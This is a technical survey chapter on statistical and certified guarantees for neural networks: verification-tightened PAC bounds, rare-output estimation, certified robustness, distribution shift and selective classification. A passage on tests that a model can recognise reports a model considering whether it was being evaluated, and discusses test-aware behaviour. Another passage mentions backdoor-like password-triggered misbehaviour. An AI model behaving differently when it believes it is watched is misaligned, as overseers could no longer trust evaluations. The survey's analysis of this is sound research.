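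Formal verification can show how a network behaves on infinitely many inputs, whereas a test shows how it behaves on one. A verifier takes an image that the network classifies correctly and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it. If the proof succeeds and the true label is also the same for all these images, the network makes no errors on them.

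Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, propose using such proofs to tighten a test bound. Let Δ be the verified region and p_Δ the probability that a new input falls inside it. Every error lies outside Δ, so

R(h) = (1 − p_Δ) × (error rate outside Δ).

Their explicit bound has almost the same form as Hoeffding's inequality. For a large test set, it replaces the margin √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) with approximately √( ln(1/δ) / (2n(1 + p_Δ)) ). Even a region that contains nearly all inputs would reduce the margin by less than 30 percent. They also give an implicit version and solve it numerically. For 100 test points and an error rate of 5 percent, they calculate that verifying a region with 21 percent of the probability would halve the chance that the original bound fails.

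However, the derivation mistakenly compares the risk over all inputs with errors on only the test points outside Δ, and the resulting bound can fail with probability greater than δ. Suppose half of all inputs lie in Δ and the network is wrong on all the others, so its risk is 50 percent. With 10,000 test points and δ set to one in a million, the explicit bound permits a gap of 2.15 percentage points. The errors behave like 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, so the observed error rate falls more than 2.15 points below 50 percent in about nine samples per million, instead of the one that δ allows.

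The equation for R(h) still supports a sound version of the idea. Suppose Δ contains 99.9 percent of inputs. If the developer tests the network on 3 million random inputs from outside Δ and finds no errors, the error rate outside is at most one in a million, and the population risk is at most one in a billion. The developer has to draw about 3 billion inputs from D to find those 3 million, but only the 3 million need labels. Verification therefore reduces the number of labels needed, and it also reduces the number of inputs needed if a simulator can produce the unverified ones directly.

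Knowing Δ adds little if the developer has already labelled every test point. Five errors in 100 tests give an exact upper limit of about 10 percent on the error rate. If a third of the inputs lie in Δ, the five errors must have occurred among the other 66 or so points, but the limit is still about 10 percent.

The developer also has to know p_Δ. Walker and Lomuscio suggest counting how many points of a separate sample fall inside Δ, computing an exact lower confidence limit, and adding to δ the chance that this limit is wrong. They leave practical use to future work. The method is very hard to apply to photographs, because a new photograph practically never lies within a tiny distance of an old one, so neighbourhoods around test images contain almost none of the probability. The prospects are better when the input consists of a few numbers, as in ACAS Xu, whose developers already have a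 table of right answers. The MLEAP Consortium found that current tools mostly verify local properties, with exceptions for networks with few inputs.

*Perspectives on AI-ML Safety Assurance* similarly proposes specifying and verifying a network's behaviour over volumes of its input space instead of at points. Its minimum goal is one error in 100,000 inferences. That would be a hundredfold improvement on the supposed ceiling but still far short of the requirement for flight controls.

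### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A developer who has access to a network's weights can do more than wait for it to fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how well one can estimate the probability of an output that random sampling would almost never produce. Unlike the developer of an image classifier, Wu and Hilton specify the input distribution with a formula, and a program can check whether the output occurred, so no one has to label anything.

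They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. The rare event was that a particular token received the highest score of the 48,262 in the vocabulary. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, more than the zero-failure rule requires for a rate of one in a billion. So a test of that size is feasible for a small model when inputs are free and checking is automatic. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

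Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the event more common, and correct for this by weighting each input by its original probability divided by its probability under q. Suppose an input has three tokens, each drawn evenly from 1,000, and the event occurs only when all three are "x", which has a probability of one in a billion. If q instead gives "x" a probability of one half in each position, the event occurs in about one sample out of eight. Each occurrence has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or eight in a billion. Counting the other samples as zero, the expected average is again one in a billion.

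A good q is hard to find. One method uses gradients to find which tokens tend to raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more common in each position separately. The other changes an input one token at a time and favours inputs with a high target score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other two methods record the model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolate, so they do not need to find an input that triggers the event. The better of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. It then combines the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. If the event requires two unusual conditions that each occur in one input out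 of 30,000, then 65,536 samples will contain each condition about twice, but almost certainly never both in the same sample. The 4.3 billion artificial combinations will include a few with both, and the estimate will be about one in a billion. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve hardly improved on guessing the same probability for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the token-by-token method did better on smaller models and the search for combinations did better on larger ones.

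Wu and Hilton nevertheless see a reason to pursue extrapolation. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling fails, but treating the output as random immediately gives an accurate probability. A language model that misbehaves only in response to a secret password might present a similar problem. Importance sampling in effect searches for bad inputs, so training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers retrain a model on inputs that made it fail. Training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate could reduce failures that no search had found.

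### Later estimators

Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, partly because their error measure was infinite for an estimate of zero. Users who need these methods don't know the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore introduced an error measure that remains finite at zero and compared the methods on the same models without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that triggered them and returned zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all where the true probability was smallest.

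Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many examples of the model's internal activity and keeps those that come closest to making the model output the target token. It then makes varied copies of those examples and repeats the selection with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the examples pass at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The copies must remain realistic, so the method draws them from a distribution fitted to the model's ordinary activity.

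When errors in both directions were weighted about equally, this method did better than the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety assessment, and the new method produced some severe ones, particularly for hexadecimal text. Parulekar and Liu traced these to the fitted distribution.

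*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends the problem to complete answers by estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question. The method modifies the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, samples answers from that version and reweights them. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 harmless answers from the original model would show only that the probability is below 0.6 percent.

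*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average loss without samples. The method calculates how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer, and both theory and experiments show that it can use much less computation than sampling. This is the strongest theoretical result for methods of this kind, but it concerns wide, simple networks with random weights. Training creates dependencies between weights that the calculation would have to take into account.

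All these methods produce estimates rather than proofs, although importance sampling also provides some guaranteed lower bounds on the event's probability. If an input triggers the event, the event is at least as probable as that input. If the estimate is unbiased, it equals the true probability on average, and because it is never negative, it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5 percent of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95 percent confidence.

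Showing that a network is safe requires an upper bound on its failure rate, and importance sampling is generally no better than ordinary testing at providing one. Both p and q have total probability 1, so q cannot make every input more common. If the failures lie among inputs that q makes rarer, tests under q that find no failures are weaker evidence of safety than the same number of ordinary tests. A developer could rule this out by proving that the network is correct on those inputs, which is what verifying a region does. Compact proofs of accuracy bound the error over the whole distribution, but so far only for very small networks.

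Without such a proof, the only way to check an estimate is to compare it with direct sampling, which is impossible for the probabilities that matter most. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs only a model's answers and so works on commercial systems. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were available, and the paper claims accuracy only within that range. Butler and Finelli had likewise argued that a method's success at predicting moderate failure rates in software is little reason to trust its predictions of extremely low ones.

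## Guarantees against altered inputs

The failure rates discussed so far apply to inputs drawn at random from D and do not cover inputs that an attacker has slightly altered to make the network fail. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that such alterations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so ordinary testing misses them.

### Robust risk

Fix a distance ρ, and count a model h as wrong on an image x with label y if any image within ρ of x gets an answer other than y. The robust risk is the probability of such an error on the next draw from D:

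R_ρ(h) = P( some x′ within distance ρ of x has h(x′) ≠ y ).

When ρ is zero, this is the population risk, and it never decreases as ρ increases. The definition assumes that changes of size ρ or less never alter the correct label. The distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, an attacker can change one number by half its range, or all of them by about two of the 256 brightness levels.

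A model can have zero population risk and still have a high robust risk. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) construct an example, which in two dimensions works as follows. All inputs lie on a circle of radius 1. Half the time, the input is one of the four corners of a square inscribed in the circle, and its label is "yes". Otherwise it is a point well outside the square, such as (1, 0), and its label is "no". The network answers "yes" inside the square and on its edge, and "no" elsewhere.

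This network is right on every input, so its population risk is 0. But each "yes" input sits on a corner of the square, where the slightest outward push changes the answer, so the robust risk is 1/2 for any small ρ > 0. Even a random push leaves the square with probability 3/4. In d dimensions the square becomes a cube, and a random push leaves it with probability 1 − 1/2ᵈ.

### One input or the whole distribution

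A robustness certificate for a single input x shows that the model gives the same answer to every input within ρ of x. It requires no assumption about D. If an attacker has already altered an image by at most ρ, a certificate for the altered image shows that the model would have given the original the same answer. However, as Brau and colleagues stress, the certificate does not show that the answer is correct. If a network confidently classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it also classifies every image within ρ of that photograph as a cat.

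A guarantee over the distribution bounds the robust risk. A developer who can certify individual inputs can get such a guarantee from fresh labelled data. A held-back image counts as a success only if the network classifies it correctly and the certificate covers distance ρ. The number of failures is at least the number of robust errors, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid upper bound on the robust risk, as in an ordinary test. If 7,000 of 10,000 held-back images succeed, the robust risk is at most 31.2 percent at 95 percent confidence.

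Certificates are hard to compute. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is stable around an input is NP-complete, and in the worst case known methods take time exponential in the network's size. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), tools that check the neighbourhood of one input can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while existing tools that check all confident answers at once can handle only tens.

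### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network f by certifying a vote instead. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. Suppose f chooses the winning class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer to every image closer than

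r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the standard bell curve to its left. If p_B is 1 − p_A, this simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy images, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the alteration is small, the distributions overlap heavily, so the probability that f outputs a given class cannot differ much between them. The worst possible f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the alteration. For this f, an alteration of size s reduces the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). In the example, an alteration of 0.3 reduces it from 0.9 to 0.75, and one of 0.64 reduces it to 0.5. Since the real f might be the worst one, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

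The formula does not depend on the size or design of f. The developer can't compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A at 99.9 percent confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The confidence level covers only the randomness of the added noise, not the draw of the image. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ, even if every copy agrees. More noise therefore allows larger radii, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

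The certificate covers the vote, not the original network. Smoothing the network with the square shows how different the two can be. Around a corner, at least three quarters of the noisy copies fall outside the square, so the vote there is "no". The smoothed network is stable but wrong at every corner, and its population risk is 1/2 instead of 0. To prevent such errors, Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a later approach that first removes the noise with an image-generating model, so that an existing classifier can be used. The model removes the noise imperfectly, and the paper improves the results by training the classifier to tolerate the model's errors.

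Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time, so certifying the 10,000 test images would take about 42 hours. An ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computing time by giving up the guarantee for each input. Its method approves an answer if a quickly computed score passes a threshold, which is set by conformal risk control on unlabelled images. On average, at most a share α of future inputs are then approved even though an attacker has changed the answer. The calibration images are unaltered, so the target for them has to be stricter than α. In one version of the method, with σ = 0.5 and alterations of up to 0.14, an α of 5 percent requires a target of about 2.7 percent.

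On ImageNet at that distance, smoothing certified 70 percent of images using 2,000 runs of the network per image. The score that takes less computation approved 56 percent using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the answer. If false approvals were limited to 5 percent of all inputs, up to about 9 percent of the approved answers could be false.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

Single inputs can also be certified by limiting how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the top class's score leads the next by a margin m, no alteration smaller than m/(L√2) can change the answer. With L = 1, a margin of 0.7 rules out a changed answer for any alteration within a radius of about 0.5, and computing this radius takes one run of the network and no random sampling.

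Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L for an ordinary network, but it is usually much larger than necessary. Ten layers that can each stretch a change threefold give an L of 59,049. Researchers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to two billion weights. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate for the given distance.

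| Method | Dataset | Distance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Lipschitz network, 2 billion weights (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network, 2 billion weights (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
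| Lipschitz network, 512 million weights (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz network, 512 million weights (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

At a distance of 1.0 on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier from 2019 still has the higher certified accuracy, but it needs 100,000 runs per image, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. An alteration of that size can change 1,000 pixel values by only 8 brightness levels each, so even the best of these results leave most photographs unprotected against changes that a viewer would hardly notice.

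### Certifying confident answers in general

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, bound how often a network's confident answers are fragile. For each image in a random sample, they record the network's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, and the distance to the nearest image that it classifies differently. A "robustness oracle", which can be any program that checks one input at a time, measures this distance.

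For a distance ρ and a confidence κ, a counterexample is an image with confidence of at least κ and a measured distance below ρ. If we plot each image by its distance and confidence, the counterexamples fill a quadrant with its corner at (ρ, κ). The method needs a sample that is an ε-net, meaning that it has at least one point in every such quadrant whose probability is at least ε. If such a sample contains no counterexample for some ρ and κ, then counterexamples for that pair have a probability below ε.

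The number of images needed for an ε-net depends on ε, on the permitted failure probability δ and on the VC dimension of these regions, which is 2. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels, classes or weights, because the images and the network matter only through the two recorded numbers. To turn the result into a statement about confident answers, Blohm and colleagues divide by p_min, a lower limit on the share of inputs with confidence of at least κ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every ρ and for every κ up to a maximum that the sample determines. If the sample contains no counterexample, then

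P( measured distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ ) < ε/p_min.

With ε = 0.0001 and both p_min and δ at 0.01, fewer than 1 percent of the confident answers are fragile. This guarantee requires 989,534 images but no labels, because it concerns stability, not correctness. For a single pair of ρ and κ chosen in advance, a version of the zero-failure rule would need about 53,000 images. The additional images allow the pair to be chosen after seeing the results.

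Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The largest had about 9.5 million weights, nearly as many as the example network, and took between 39 minutes and five hours to certify. In 211 of 230 runs, the results on 10,000 test images were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 runs amount to a failure rate of 8 percent, while the guarantee permits 1 percent. Most of these failures came from two network designs, and the researchers suspect that the data used for certification differed from the test data.

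That suspicion is plausible, because they did not have a million independent photographs and instead added random noise to validation images. They also prove a version of the theorem for this situation, in which the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ), where Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. With the settings above, the bound reaches 100 percent when Λ is only 0.005. The good test results suggest that adding noise changed the two recorded numbers much less than it changed the images.

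The meaning of the guarantee also depends on the oracle. For the largest networks, Blohm and colleagues used an attack that searches for a nearby image with a different answer. The attack may find one at a distance of 0.1 and miss another at 0.05. The guarantee therefore limits how often this attack succeeds, but a better attack might succeed more often. For smaller networks they used a verifier that proves a lower limit on the distance, with 31,635 images and a weaker bound of 5 percent. Both guarantees are about images drawn from D. A user who receives an altered image cannot rely on the network's confidence in it, because the attacker may have changed that too.

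### The universal law of robustness

These methods measure the stability of a network that somebody has already trained. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large a network has to be before it can fit noisy data smoothly. Take n training examples with d-dimensional inputs, and labels between −1 and 1 that contain noise of variance σ². Suppose a model with p weights has an average squared training error of at most σ² − ε, so it has fitted part of the noise. Then with high probability over the draw of the data, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

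L ≥ (ε/σ) · √( nd/p ),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Merely fitting n labels takes about n weights, but keeping L at a fixed moderate size while doing so takes about n times d.

The theorem requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, which means any function with a moderate Lipschitz constant is close to its average on almost all inputs when d is large. Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere have this property. If d = 3,072, L = 1 and the constant in the definition is 1, such a function differs from its average by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in two million.

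Bubeck and Sellke's proof uses the union bound again. Suppose the labels are random, each +1 or −1. A fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L can't take both values often, so it takes one of them with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Because many labels of each kind occur, the probability that f matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a class of N functions, the probability that any of them matches is at most N times as large. So the class is unlikely to contain a matching function unless ln N is at least about nd/L². For a network with p weights of reasonable size, ln N is roughly proportional to p. Without a limit on the size of the weights, a single number with enough digits could encode any function, and the law would fail.

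For the example network, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. With 10 million weights, √(nd/p) is 3.9. If we ignore the constants and take d to be 3,072, the network is about 15 times too small to fit noisy labels smoothly. But photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective dimension". They cite estimates of slightly above 10 for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet. The example network would be large enough at any effective dimension below 200. If its labels contain no noise, the law does not restrict it.

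Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) show in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* how much the result depends on the distribution. For arbitrary distributions on a bounded space, they prove only that L is at least about √(n/p). This bound is 0.07 for the example network, which is too small to be a real restriction.

Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In earlier work on handwritten digits by other researchers, accuracy under attack jumped from 10 to 90 percent at about 200,000 weights and kept rising up to three million. The law suggests one to ten million. For ImageNet it suggests 10 to 100 billion, well above the two billion in the largest network of Hu and colleagues. Their results fit the general idea, since widening the network fourfold on 400 ImageNet classes raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9 to 30.0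 percent. However, more weights don't make up for too few images. On CIFAR-10 without additional data, a network with four times as many weights had lower certified accuracy at the larger distances.

### What the law means for generalisation bounds

A network with 154 million weights would have a finite-class bound of about 185, compared with 47 for the example network. The size that smooth fitting seems to require therefore makes the classical bound four times worse. Bubeck and Sellke offer a partial way out, which is to count only smooth functions. For a finite class of functions with Lipschitz constant L, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, they bound the generalisation gap by a constant times

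L · √( ln|H| / (nd) ),

plus terms that shrink as 1/√n. Compared with the classical bound, this has an additional factor of d in the denominator. For the example network with L = 1, the square root is 1.2. That is a great improvement on 47, but still vacuous, and the constant is unspecified. Nobody can confirm isoperimetry for photographs either.

The law of robustness follows from this bound. If a model has fitted part of the noise, its training error is at least ε below its population risk, because no model can predict the noise in new labels. Any valid bound on this gap must be at least ε, so L·√(p/(nd)) must be at least of order ε. The bound therefore can't be small for networks that fit noise, however smooth they are.

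Enough weights make a smooth fit possible but do not guarantee good predictions. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd weights are enough by constructing a model that stores every training input and places a small smooth bump around it, with the height of its label. This model fits all the labels, and small changes to a training image hardly affect its output. But away from the training images it always outputs 0, so it is a smooth version of the papaya memoriser. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the robust version of the gap, which compares worst-case squared errors within distance ρ. For a model that fits the training data exactly, this gap is at least σ² − L²ρ². With σ = 0.3, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, it is at least 0.08, although the robust training error is at most 0.01. When labels are noisy, low error on altered training images is therefore weak evidence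 of low robust risk. Much of this gap may be noise that no model could predict, as in benign overfitting.

### Stable networks that training may not find

The example with the square comes from a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about networks without label noise. It covers fully connected networks with d-dimensional inputs, a yes-or-no output, at least 2d units in the first hidden layer and common activation functions such as ReLU. For a large family of distributions in which the two classes are a fixed distance apart, some network classifies all the training and validation data correctly but is unstable on nearly half of them. With 60,000 examples in total, this share is at least 49 percent with a probability above 99.999 percent.

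A stable network with the same design also exists. It moves each side of the cube outwards by half the gap to the "no" inputs, so every input is some distance from the boundary. The two networks can have identical weights and differ only by arbitrarily small amounts in the constants added at each unit. Both have zero training error and zero validation error, so minimising error alone doesn't favour the stable one. Penalising large weights doesn't help, because scaling down everything before the final yes-or-no decision leaves all the answers unchanged.

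This does not show that gradient descent would choose the unstable network. A procedure that places the boundary as far as possible from the data would avoid it in this example. The instability is easy to detect, since in high dimensions almost any random push to a "yes" input reveals it. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that training on altered inputs could solve the problem, but note that checking every alteration around each input can be overwhelming when d is large.

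The theorem also concerns verification. Suppose that a few of the cube's 2ᵈ corners lie slightly further out, exactly on the boundary of the stable network. The training and validation data almost certainly include none of them, so a developer could certify the network on every available example even though it is unstable at those corners. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed to rule out such instability grows exponentially with d.

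That conclusion applies to a guarantee for every possible input. A developer who only wants to limit the robust risk can still use the zero-failure rule. If all 10,000 held-back images are correctly classified and certified, the robust risk is at most 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence, regardless of where the network fails. This bound does not cover an attacker who can choose the starting image, because the attacker can pick images that are unlikely under D.

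The constructed tasks differ from image recognition. Half of the probability lies exactly on the corners of a cube, and the unstable network's boundary passes through them. A small random change to a corner input therefore nearly always changes the answer, whereas such changes rarely affect the answers of real networks. For 3,072-dimensional images, the required first layer would also have about 19 million weights, more than the whole example network. So the theorem is best read as a limit on what low error alone can establish, not as a prediction about trained image classifiers. Cryptographers have also found that, under standard assumptions, a network can contain hidden faults that no efficient test can detect.

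## Guarantees when deployment differs from training

Even without an attacker, a network can receive inputs unlike those its developer tested, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or users ask new questions. As before, let D be the distribution of the training and test images, and let D′ be the distribution of the images the network receives in use. Any difference between D and D′ is a distribution shift. Let R(h) and R′(h) be the error rates of the model h under D and D′, respectively.

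Bounds based on compression, stability or held-out images limit R(h), the risk under the training distribution D. Their proofs compare an average over draws from D with its expected value under D, so the bounds don't limit the risk under the deployment distribution D′. The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction no longer holds either, because an image from D′ is not exchangeable with the calibration images. Bounds on robust risk cover small alterations to images, but only if the original images are drawn from D.

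Without more information, the best available limit is

R′(h) ≤ R(h) + TV(D, D′),

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event. Suppose night scenes make up 2 percent of D and 30 percent of D′, and the distributions are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.28. A pedestrian detector that fails on every night scene and nowhere else errs on 2 percent of inputs in testing and 30 percent in use, which is exactly the increase that the formula permits.

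### The domain-adaptation bound

Total variation is often too strict a measure. It equals 1 whenever the two distributions have no inputs in common, for instance because a new camera stamps the time on every picture, even if the stamp never affects the network's answers. Domain adaptation is the study of how to carry a model over from one distribution to another. Since 2006, researchers in this field have used narrower measures that depend on the class of models H. One of them, the discrepancy, is the largest change in how often two models in H disagree:

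disc(D, D′) = max over g and h in H of | P_D(g ≠ h) − P_D′(g ≠ h) |.

The classical bound also contains the best joint error λ, which is the smallest value of R(f) + R′(f) that any single model f in H achieves. For every h in H,

R′(h) ≤ R(h) + disc(D, D′) + λ.

To prove the bound, let f be the model with the lowest joint error. Whenever h is wrong under D′, either f is wrong too or the two disagree, so R′(h) is at most R′(f) + P_D′(h ≠ f). Replacing D′ with D in the last term adds at most the discrepancy. Under D, the two models can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so P_D(h ≠ f) is at most R(h) + R(f). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

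A developer can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled images, but λ depends on the labels in deployment. Suppose a filter has learned perfectly which uploaded pictures are illegal, and a new law then bans a further 10 percent of uploads. The uploads themselves do not change, so the discrepancy is zero. But any model misclassifies each newly banned picture under either the old law or the new one, so λ is 0.10, and the filter now errs on 10 percent of uploads. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that learners that see only unlabelled inputs from D′ cannot avoid an error of the order of λ. They also note that all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for simple classes.

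The discrepancy term is useless for the example network. Its 10 million weights are more than enough to allow two settings that agree on all 50,000 training images and disagree on every one of 10,000 new images, so the discrepancy between the two samples is 1 even if nothing has shifted.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing can itself create a distribution shift, because developers test a language model on tasks written for that purpose, while users give it real ones. If the model can tell these apart, a test result bounds its failure rate only on inputs that look like tests. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-deployment test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

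A model that considers whether a task is a test may still judge wrongly. But suppose a model could tell test tasks from real ones 90 percent of the time when both were equally common. No rule can succeed at this more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the test and real task distributions, so TV would have to be at least 0.8. A perfect test record would then be compatible with failure on 80 percent of real tasks.

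A model that can tell when it is being tested need not behave any worse in use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes someone is testing it. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its model recognises tests but little about how this changes what the model does. An invariant model's test results would carry over to real use unless the two differed in some other way. However, invariance is a further assumption about the model, and the test results alone cannot confirm it. Drawing the test tasks at random from records of real use would make this assumption unnecessary, as long as nothing in the test setting revealed that it was a test.

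### Learners that answer only when certain

A learner can also cope with shift by abstaining when the data do not determine the answer. Rivest and Sloan proposed a strict version in 1988, in which the learner must be reliable (it never gives a wrong answer) and useful (it seldom abstains). El-Yaniv and Wiener later worked out the best possible learner of this kind, under the name "perfect selective classification". It answers only where all the models that fit the training data agree.

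Suppose the rules have the form "answer yes if x is below a", the largest training example labeled "yes" is 0.42, and the smallest labeled "no" is 0.47. Every threshold between these numbers fits the data. All of them give "yes" for 0.30 and "no" for 0.60, so the learner gives those answers. At 0.45, some give "yes" and others "no", so the learner abstains. No learner could safely answer there, because either label might be the true one.

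If the true rule is a threshold and the labels contain no mistakes, every answer the learner gives is correct. This guarantee has no ε or δ, and it applies to each input separately, so it holds under any shift in the inputs. Only the abstention rate depends on the distribution. With n training examples from a continuous distribution D, the expected probability that a new input from D falls in the gap between the two labels is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.004 percent for 50,000 examples. But if the gap runs from 0.42 to 0.47 and every deployment input falls inside it, the learner never answers.

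With a slightly richer class, the learner may abstain on every new input. Suppose the true rule is "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it, and all the training examples are labeled "no". A tiny interval around any new point would fit the data, so the learner can't rule out "yes" there. For rectangles, Kivinen showed in 1990 that a reliable and useful learner needs an exponential number of examples, even under a uniform distribution with no shift.

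In an overparameterised class, this problem arises for practically every new input. Among the models that the example network can express, some fit all 50,000 training images and label a new photograph "cat", while others fit equally well and label it "dog". The learner therefore answers only on images it has already seen with their labels. It is perfectly reliable but, like the papaya memoriser, of little use on new images.

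A developer could instead train 20 networks from different starting weights and answer only where they agree. This would produce many more answers but lose the guarantee, which requires the true rule to be among the models the learner compares. Networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

The requirement that some model fits the training data without error is also fragile. One wrong label can mean that no threshold fits the data, or can make the learner certain of a wrong answer. A tolerant version answers only where all models with a training error of at most ν agree. For thresholds with 50,000 correctly labelled examples and ν = 1 percent, the boundary can move past 500 examples in either direction, so the learner abstains on about 2 percent of inputs from D. The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only agreement with every model whose training error is at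 most ν.

### Reliable answers to altered inputs

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to inputs that an attacker has altered. Its robustly reliable learner either abstains or returns an answer with a radius η. The answer is correct if the true rule lies in H and the attacker has moved the input by less than η.

The meaning of "correct" depends on the application. If the learner must give the true label of the altered input, the attack makes no difference, because an answer on which all consistent models agree is right however the input was produced. If it must recover the label of the original input, every point within η of the altered input must lie in the region of agreement and have the same label. In the threshold example, the input 0.30 is 0.12 below the disputed gap. If an attacker moved an input to 0.30 by less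 than 0.12, the original was below 0.42, where the label is also "yes", so the radius is 0.12.

This guarantee is stronger than a robustness certificate from smoothing or a Lipschitz constant. Balcan and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every input always qualifies for such a certificate. The stronger guarantee requires assuming that the true rule belongs to H.

For linear separators, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, the learner can find the radius by searching for the nearest point where two consistent separators disagree. Balcan and colleagues also bound how often it can answer when inputs come from a family of bell-shaped distributions, scaled so that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. For example, after an attacker moves inputs by up to 0.05, the learner can still report a radius of at least 0.05 for at least 80 percent of them,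 less a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

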